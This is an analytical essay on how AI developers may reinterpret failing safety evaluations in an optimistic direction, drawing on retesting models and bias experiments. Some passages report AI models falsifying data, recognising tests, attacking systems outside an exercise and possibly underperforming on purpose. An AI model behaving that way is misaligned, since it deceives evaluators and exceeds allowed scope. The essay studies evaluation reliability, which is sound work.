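# Directional bias in how AI developers reinterpret failing safety evaluations

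## What it means to reinterpret a failing safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability or behaves badly. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these tests to inform decisions about training, use and release, but somebody has to judge what the scores mean. When a result looks bad, they may conclude that the model is dangerous, that the test was flawed, that the threshold was too strict, or that the behaviour would never occur outside the test. Any of these conclusions can be correct. It is unclear whether such judgments err more often towards "safe" than towards "dangerous". A bias of this kind would be worse than random error because its effects would add up over many judgments, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

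### What developers test for

Developers run two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do or help someone do. Alignment evaluations check whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, points out that a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, since a perfectly obedient model may help a criminal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

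A danger threshold is a score or described ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Many important thresholds are descriptions. OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models can reach the threshold for automated AI research by becoming able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. No single test can establish whether a model meets either description. Developers run relevant tests, often attach an indicative score to each, and then argue from the scores to the description, and this last step leaves the most room for reinterpretation.

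Crossing a threshold can also halt a developer's work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

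### Why a high score is a warning and not a proof

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, that triggers some protective step. The procedure implicitly assumes that if evaluators cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, it is probably safe to deploy. That inference holds only if success at the proxy tasks is necessary for success at the harmful acts, but the procedure does not require it to be sufficient.

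In biology, a high score on a written test may be weak evidence that a model helps people do laboratory work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. When Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory know-how, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed it as "High" in biology as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

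A failing result is one that counts against safety when read at face value, such as a score above a danger threshold or an observed harmful behaviour. A rule-out is a developer's conclusion that a model has not reached a danger threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. For chemical and biological tests, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats human experts' score as a natural cutoff, below which there is some ground for ruling the risk out.

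Even with a perfect test, ruling out a capability takes more data than one might expect. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to decide whether *k* successes in *n* independent trials are enough to conclude that a model's true success rate *p* is below a safety limit *p*₀. The easiest case is when the model never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at 299 trials. Twenty trials without a success rule out very little, because a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all twenty about 12% of the time.

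### What a low score can mean

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose a model solves a hacking challenge on one attempt in five. An evaluator who allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20%. One who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works, will record 89%. The model is the same in both cases, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

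The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and software that lets the model revise its own work step by step. These can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds because of under-elicitation, which is elicitation so weak that the score understates what the model can do. Protective measures therefore have to allow for more ability than the test showed, and nobody can be certain how much more.

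A low score may mean a weak model or a weak test. Reed and colleagues give the example of a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI ran a version in which the model had to pick a single correct answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%, which looked like no progress. SecureBio later ran its harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Refusals can also hide ability. Astra scored 63.33% on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound.

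The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra through a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Given this and a three-day testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

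### Five moves

A reinterpretation is a judgment, made after seeing a result, that changes what the result is taken to show. Most reinterpretations fall into five types, each of which has a legitimate use.

A developer can discount a bad result as unrepresentative. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. In findings that OpenAI published, the institute accepted that the attacks would be notably weaker evidence about real behaviour if Astra launched them only when it correctly reasoned that the targets were fake. But in earlier incidents, models from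 other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting out of scope, and the institute began follow-up experiments. A discount is legitimate when it rests on a specific reason that somebody then checks, and when the same reason would count against a good result. Awareness of being tested would count against a good result, as Apollo's caution shows.

The counterpart to reinterpreting a failing result is accepting a good one without checking elicitation, which leaves less trace because nothing seems to need explaining. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking the gaps. This can be reasonable if the score is so far below the threshold that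 no plausible improvement in elicitation would raise it enough, but somebody has to estimate the improvement first. Some good results should look odd in themselves. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, each task offered five candidate molecules, of which exactly one bound to its target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra, the stronger model, scored 0.0%. Picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the zero may well reflect how Astra handled the format rather than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI retired the test, mainly because a variable name in the test environment had given away the number of correct answers.

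Re-running a test after a bad result is often good practice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then built a new set of 20 more recent flaws. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. The alarming finding stood, and OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The re-run was sound because the new test could expose the ability at least as well as the old one, and because OpenAI reported both results. Re-running only after bad results and stopping at the first good one meets neither condition, however careful each run is. The same applies to re-asking people, as Anthropic did with respondents to a staff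 survey about its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Changing the threshold is harder to police, because early thresholds are often rough. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for three new biology tests based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called the task difficult and expected to revise them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying it did so to track the threat better. A revision is easiest to defend when the developer makes it before the next model's results arrive and reports how past models fare under both versions. Revisions can also be more cautious. A developer framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets "alert thresholds" meant to trip before a model becomes dangerous, and provides for adjusting them if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

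The last move is to replace a failed numerical test with expert judgment. Once models score near the maximum, a test no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. OpenAI retired several cyber tests for this reason and relied partly on expert-led assessments. Its experts supervised Astra as it built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. They then determined that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections of the public release, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. Here expert judgment supported the finding of danger. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Expert judgment is a fair substitute if the experts decide beforehand what would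 lead them to call a model dangerous. Developers seldom publish such criteria. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025 and found that none stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

### Signed error

Distinguishing directional bias from general inaccuracy requires the direction of each error as well as its size. Signed error, which is the estimate minus the outcome, gives both. On a scale where higher numbers mean more danger, a negative signed error means the estimate was too optimistic.

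Suppose a developer estimates that each of two models can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and both turn out to complete 50%. Each error is −30 points, so the average error is −30. A second developer makes one error of −30 and one of +30, so its average error is zero. Someone who recorded only the sizes of the errors would rate the two developers as equally good.

The outcome is hard to establish because nobody observes a model's true ability directly, so later and stronger testing usually serves as a proxy. In the virology case, OpenAI's version of the test implied no gain from o1 to o3, but SecureBio's version later showed a gain of nine points. The signed error is therefore about −9, though the two versions do not share a scale.

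### A leaning process, a wrong conclusion, a bad motive

Critics and defenders of AI developers often talk past each other because they don't distinguish between a biased process, a wrong conclusion, and a bad motive.

If a football referee checks the video only when the visiting team scores, the procedure favours the home side, and one can know this without watching a match. Yet every goal the referee disallows may have been offside, and the final score may be the same as under a fair procedure. The referee may also honestly believe that only the visitors' goals were doubtful. Similarly, a developer that investigates alarming results but accepts reassuring ones without checking has a process biased towards concluding that its model is safe, though the model may still be safe and the staff may be sincere.

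Whether the process is biased, whether a conclusion is wrong, and what the developer's motive was are questions that need different evidence. Evidence of a biased process can come from learning what triggers a second look and what ends it, or from a long record of errors and their directions. Only an outcome or a better test can show that a conclusion was wrong. Judging motive requires knowing what people intended, which outsiders rarely do, but the other two questions can be answered without it.

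*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The case argued that the system lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who had built the case. They found that the main claim was under-specified and that the case did not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed in its tests. These faults weaken the argument for safety, but they do not establish that the model could scheme. Nor does confirmation bias imply that the people who built the case were dishonest.

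## How one-sided checking produces optimistic error

One-sided checking means re-examining bad results more often or more strictly than good ones. Even if every check is sound, the resulting estimates will be too favourable on average.

*Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974) describes a similar case in physics. After Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, later measurements rose gradually before settling at a higher number. Feynman thought this happened because physicists looked for a mistake when their value was well above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when it was close to his. This is an anecdote, but the mechanism is simple enough to calculate.

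### A model of retesting

Suppose an AI model has a true ability *a* on some test, and each run gives a score of *a* + σ*Z*, where σ is the size of the noise and *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve, which averages zero. The developer reports any score below the danger threshold *T*. If the score is *T* or higher, the developer suspects a fluke, reruns the test and reports the second score.

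If scores above 50 fail and two runs would give 60 and 45, the developer reports 45 whichever comes first. It retests after a 60 and gets 45, but it accepts a first result of 45 without retesting, so it never learns that a second run would have given 60.

To find the average error, let *z* = (*T* − *a*)/σ, the distance from ability to threshold in units of noise. Let φ(*z*) be the height of the bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) the chance that *Z* falls below *z*.

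1. The first score stands whenever *Z* < *z*, which has probability Φ(*z*). These cases add *a*Φ(*z*) + σ∫*t*φ(*t*)d*t* to the average reported score, with the integral running from −∞ to *z*.
2. The slope of φ at *t* is −*t*φ(*t*), so the integral equals −φ(*z*). It is negative because these cases leave out the highest draws.
3. The developer retests in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − Φ(*z*). The noise in the second run is independent of the first and averages zero, so these cases add *a*(1 − Φ(*z*)).
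4. Adding the two contributions gives an average reported score of *a* − σφ(*z*).

The average signed error is therefore −σφ(*z*), which is always negative, meaning optimistic. The error is largest, about 0.4σ, when the model's ability is exactly at the threshold, and it shrinks to about 0.05σ when the ability is 2σ away. One-sided retesting does little to hide that a model is far over the threshold, but it distorts the results for models close to it.

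If the threshold is 50 and the noise is 10 points, roughly the noise in a test of 25 independent pass-or-fail tasks, then for a model with a true ability of 55, *z* is −0.5 and φ(*z*) is 0.352. The average reported score is about 51.5, an error of about −3.5. Averaging the two scores after a flag, instead of discarding the first, only halves the error, because scores that are high by chance are still pulled down while scores that are low by chance go unchecked. A developer that retested only after low scores would have an average error of +3.5.

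In the model, the two runs have independent noise. If real runs share some of their noise, perhaps because both use the same badly worded prompt, the error is smaller, but the retest is also less informative.

### Trading false alarms for misses

Now suppose a flag counts only if a second run repeats it. The table compares this rule with a single run and with averaging two runs for every model. The dangerous model has an ability of 55 and the safe one 45, and the threshold and noise are unchanged.

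| Rule | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm for the safe model | Average runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 31% | 31% | 1 |
| A flag must be repeated | 52% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Average of two runs for every model | 24% | 24% | 2 |

Requiring a repeat lowers the false alarm rate by 21 percentage points and raises the miss rate by the same amount. The two rates still sum to 62%, so for this pair of models the extra testing only replaces false alarms with misses. Averaging reduces both rates, though it also uses more runs.

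Under the repeat rule, the developer misses the dangerous model about as often as it would with a single run and a threshold raised from 50 to 55.5. A developer that openly raised its threshold would have to defend the change, whereas retesting flagged models can look like ordinary care. Allowing more retests increases the miss rate. If the developer allows up to five runs and stops at the first score below 50, it will clear the dangerous model 84% of the time.

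The repeat rule looks better when dangerous models are rare. If 19 of every 20 models are at 45 and the other is at 55, the rule gives the wrong answer in 12% of cases, compared with 24% for averaging. But a missed dangerous model counts the same as a false alarm in these figures, and the rule still passes more than half of the dangerous models.

### Choosing among results

A developer can introduce the same bias without re-running anything, by choosing among results it already has. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses decision makers who estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest favours overestimates. The decision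 maker should therefore expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

The effect weakens when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had understated the disappointment. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

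In a safety evaluation, developers are tempted to choose the lowest danger score. Suppose a developer has three equally defensible versions of a test for the model with ability 55, each with independent noise of 10 points. The lowest of the three scores averages 46.5, and it falls below the threshold of 50 about two times in three. Real versions of a test usually share tasks or data, which makes the effect smaller. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes Smith and Winkler's remedy as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This remedy pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates further.

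Even a single test can mislead if people look only at the models that passed it. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people systematically overvalue an uncertain prospect when they choose it because its estimate passed a threshold. When the model with ability 55 scores below 50 on one run, its score averages 43.6, which is more than 11 points too low. Over all runs the errors cancel out, because the scores that are too high balance the ones that are too low. A list of cleared models that later proved more dangerous than their scores indicated is therefore weak evidence of one-sided checking unless one also knows what happened to the models that the tests flagged.

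Analysts can also choose among several readings of one set of data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher could still find one. Under the conventional standard, this should happen 5% of the time. Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Combining both practices with choices about whether to control for gender and which of three experimental conditions to report raised it to 61%. Starting with ten observations per group and retesting after every addition, up to fifty, produced an apparent effect 22% of the time.

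To show that flexible analysis can produce false results from real data, Simmons and colleagues used it to "find" that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. They blame such errors on ambiguity combined with the desire for a result, and do not assume malice. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that the cutoff for discarding responses as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the preferred result. The psychologists wanted to find an effect, but the same flexibility would push a developer that hopes to find no danger towards false reassurance, unless it pre-registered its analysis.

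Researchers can make defensible choices and still get different results from the same data. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong one in the expected direction. The teams began with differing opinions, so a shared wish for one answer doesn't explain the spread.

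The same two researchers had earlier learned that repeating an analysis may not expose its faults. When a colleague doubted their finding that noble-sounding surnames help German careers, they re-ran their analysis and got the same result, but the colleague's better method showed no connection. A developer that retests with the same flawed method may likewise only repeat the error.

### The case for uneven scrutiny

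Defenders of uneven scrutiny can reply that bad results are often surprising, and that surprising results are more likely to be mistakes. In Bayesian reasoning, people combine new evidence with a prior, the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing that evidence. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) cites Koehler (1993) and explains that a conclusion shaped by a prior is defensible if the person weighs the evidence soundly and combines it coherently with the prior.

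Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 32% chance of being dangerous, so about two flags in three are false alarms. A model that passes has only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If a developer has time to retest only some models, it makes sense to retest the flagged ones.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends giving closer scrutiny to arguments against what one already believes. He imagines Cebes, who doesn't believe in immortal souls, hearing Socrates argue for them. Cebes would be dogmatic to reject the argument simply because its conclusion must be false. But if his disbelief makes him examine it closely and find a real flaw, that flaw is a good reason to reject the argument, and it would be just as good if someone who wanted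 the argument to succeed had found it. Contamination in a test is likewise a real fault, whatever made the developer look for it. Scientists also spend more effort on anomalies than on results their theories already explain, and Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable.

Others go further in defending such habits. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that people's opinions predictably move further apart but denies that this is irrational. In *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, Baccini and Hartmann offer a Bayesian justification for giving more weight to arguments that support one's own beliefs.

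Kelly's defence has a condition, however. Extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence skews the evidence a person ends up with, and anyone who knows this should become less confident in the beliefs that benefited. Kelly compares it to hearing about a man named Leopold from someone who passes on only the unflattering stories. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until one learns that the stories were selected, and then one has to revise that opinion. Kelly excuses people who are innocently unaware of the skew, but this excuse does not cover a developer that knows which results it chose to retest.

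Suppose the test in the example above flags a model, then passes it on an independent second run. The flag multiplies the odds of danger by nine and the pass divides them by nine, so the probability returns to its original 5%. If the developer reports only the second run, readers will think the model simply passed and has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, which understates the risk by a factor of more than eight. The developer was right to retest the model but should have reported both results.

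The Bayesian argument supports extra checking of surprising results, not unwelcome ones. It gives a developer reason to check an unexpectedly low danger score more carefully, but not a high score that the developer expected. People don't reliably follow this distinction. In one experiment, students were more likely to repeat a supposed medical test after bad news.

Even checking prompted by surprise can make a model look safer than it is. In PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, the physicist Saul Perlmutter observes that people tend to look for errors only after surprising results, so their conclusions end up closer to earlier findings. AI models generally become more capable with each generation. If a developer who checks this way bases their expectations on older, weaker models, they will tend to underestimate the new one's capabilities.

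### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

Missing a dangerous model may be far worse than raising a false alarm. The developer can allow for this by acting when the probability of danger is still low. MacCoun gives a simple formula for the probability at which to act:

*p*\* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2%. A model that passed its only run has a 0.6% probability of being dangerous and would not need them, but a model that was flagged on its first run and passed its second has a 5% probability and would. If the developer recorded only the second run, it would release the flagged model without safeguards, despite having adopted a cautious rule.

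MacCoun likewise argues that when one error would do more harm than the other, it can be reasonable to demand more proof before accepting one conclusion, but not to read the same evidence as stronger or weaker. This applies equally to people who would exaggerate danger to be cautious. They can instead act at a lower score. With the earlier noise of 10 points, acting at 40 instead of 50 cuts the chance that a single run misses the model with ability 55 from 31% to 7%, but raises the chance of a false alarm for the model with ability 45 from 31% to 69%. Other people can see this trade-off and dispute it. If the developer instead added ten points to every score, a regulator that had already chosen a cautious threshold would unknowingly apply the caution twice. If the developer's scores were ten points too low, the regulator would unknowingly lose some of its intended caution.

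## What laboratory experiments show about judging unwelcome results

The retesting model shows how one-sided checking affects a developer's estimates, but it does not show that people check this way when a result disappoints them. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have tested this since the early 1990s. Their participants judged medical tests, lawsuits and company accounts rather than AI models. But experimenters can give two groups the same evidence and vary only what each group hopes to find, which nobody can do with real developers.

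### Repeating a medical test

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the experiment that most resembles re-running a failed evaluation. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published it in 1992 as *Motivated Skepticism*. They told students that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing. Students for whom the unchanged strip was bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

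These students could favor the result they wanted without misreading the strip, just by stopping at different times. Waiting could help a student who hoped the strip would turn green, but it could only hurt one who dreaded that result. A developer that reruns a test until it passes is using the same stopping rule as a student who keeps waiting for green.

Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from cards containing unflattering information, which they turned over one at a time until they reached a decision. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while people who disliked the student soon stopped.

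Motive may be only part of the explanation. Most students in the saliva experiment presumably thought they were healthy, so a bad result would have been surprising as well as unwelcome, and checking surprising results more carefully is sound Bayesian reasoning. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise information. The card experiment is harder to explain by surprise, because liking someone is a poor reason to expect them to be clever, though people may expect it anyway.

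According to a review by Kunda (1990), people who want to be accurate choose the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate, whereas people who want a particular answer choose the methods most likely to produce it.

Expectations can distort evidence even when nobody has a stake in the answer. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which volunteers questioned suspects about a mock theft. The experimenters told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Interrogators who expected guilt were more likely to find it, which might only mean that they took the figure into account. But people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence, a difference that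 was not quite statistically significant. If the difference is real, the interrogators' expectations changed the evidence itself. Testers who expect a model to be safe could similarly distort a safety evaluation by putting less effort into elicitation.

### Giving people a side

Experimenters can use random assignment to separate the effect of motive from that of prior belief. If a coin toss decides which side someone is on, the two sides should start with the same beliefs on average, so any systematic difference in their later judgments must come from the assignment.

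In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for being within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they did not settle, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

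The experimenters told some people whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the testimony, and told others only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. As Autor explains, the hypothesis was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. AI developers are usually in the first group's position, because their staff know before seeing any scores which answer would let a release go ahead.

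A replication supports the direction of this finding, but the effect may be much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect size and consider the replication successful, partly because how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the effect of knowing their role.

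A larger study also found the bias in people's predictions, as opposed to their bargaining. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used data from 391 law students who had argued a mock Supreme Court case in class. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant, and one played a justice. Afterwards the students predicted who would win in the real court. More than 50% of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, but less than 20% of those who had argued against it did. The justices fell in between. In most classes the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less, and the gap in those classes was no smaller than in a class that had known for five days.

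Spamann points out that researchers can detect this bias without knowing the right answer. If two randomly assigned groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one group must be wrong. This is useful when the truth is hard to observe, as with a model's real abilities. However, the comparison cannot show which group is wrong. A developer's staff and a team of outside critics might disagree about a model because the staff are too optimistic, the critics are too pessimistic, or both.

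It is also unclear whether the students' bias came from wanting to win, since they made their predictions after the argument was over. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", because such biases persist after people give up the role and with it any reason to favour one side. That persistence is consistent with coherence-based reasoning, a theory that people gradually adjust their view of each piece of evidence until it fits the conclusion they are forming. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their judgments still favoured the side they had been working for.

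The cause of the bias matters more for removing it than for detecting it. Appeals to fairness do little if people already think they are being fair. In two of his classes, Spamann reminded a random half of the students that he was now asking for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect.

A more demanding exercise, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, worked better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to make such a list before predicting the award. On average, plaintiffs predicted a higher award than defendants, but the gap was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The reduction in the gap is statistically significant, but with only 49 pairs, the standard errors are compatible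 with a reduction of anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. In related work, the same researchers found that just telling people about the bias changed nothing. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

### Professional auditors

Students in a mock trial have little experience and little at stake. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. An auditor's job resembles that of an evaluator judging whether a model has passed. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether the company's proposed accounts were acceptable. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside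 investor.

Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21%, a statistically significant difference. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items themselves more favourably, but that difference was not significant. It made no difference whether auditors worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's.

The auditors in this experiment had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. Both groups rejected most of the accounts. A reviewer can thus be strict overall and still favour the client, so a developer that sometimes finds its own models dangerous may still be biased towards judging them safe.

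In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors tested whether people privately believed their biased judgments. They recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After reporting to their clients, the advisers each gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came close to a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their valuation, the advisers gave answers that together implied a gap of only about $1 million, so they knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much.

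Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win future business from the client. These schemes made no significant difference to the advisers' private valuations. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, even the advisers on a fixed fee were biased, although they had nothing to gain from it. Paying evaluators the same whether or not a model is released might therefore not be enough to make them neutral.

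The advisers also reviewed their clients' own valuations, much as an internal reviewer would. Half of those on a fixed fee endorsed their client's figure unchanged. Of the others, 56% recommended a more extreme figure and 22% a more moderate one. In this setting, a second reviewer was more likely to reinforce the bias than to correct it.

A third experiment, with another 112 participants, again found a gap between the two sides, this time of $5.2 million. The advisers were also overconfident, as 57% of them bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others, by $1.4 million to $3.5 million, but this difference could be due to chance.

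These experiments provide good evidence that taking a side can cause people to judge the same evidence differently. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI developer. The auditors worked alone on hypothetical cases for only minutes, and nobody asked them to justify their decisions. A team that evaluates a model for weeks may include colleagues who look for flaws in the team's reasoning, which could reduce the bias. But the team's members have stronger ties to their employer than the advisers had to strangers, which could increase it.

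Studies of professionals at work leave it unclear whether working for one side biases their judgement. Spamann cites research showing that practising lawyers overestimate their chances in their own cases. But lawyers have some choice over which side they work for, so they may have believed in that side before they took the job. People who choose to work for an AI developer may also have believed in the developer before they joined.

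### Near-misses

People can also become too optimistic even when they don't favour a particular result. A near-miss is an event in which only luck prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn little from near-misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. NASA, for example, tolerated recurring damage to the space shuttle.

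In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants, including people from NASA, control a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to keep driving when bad weather threatened to damage it. Everyone received the same data on how often such conditions caused a failure, but only one group also read about earlier near-misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The near-misses gave them no reason to think the rover was safer unless they doubted the failure data, and even then would have been only weak evidence of safety.

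Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger when they interpret a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. Evaluators face a similar choice when a model attacks a target outside its exercise and the target turns out to be simulated. They can record that no harm was done, or that the model launched an attack.

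### Many teams, one dataset

The experiments described so far mostly tested individuals. Many-analysts studies, such as the one on football referees, compare teams instead. That study left open whether the teams' prior opinions had influenced their answers.

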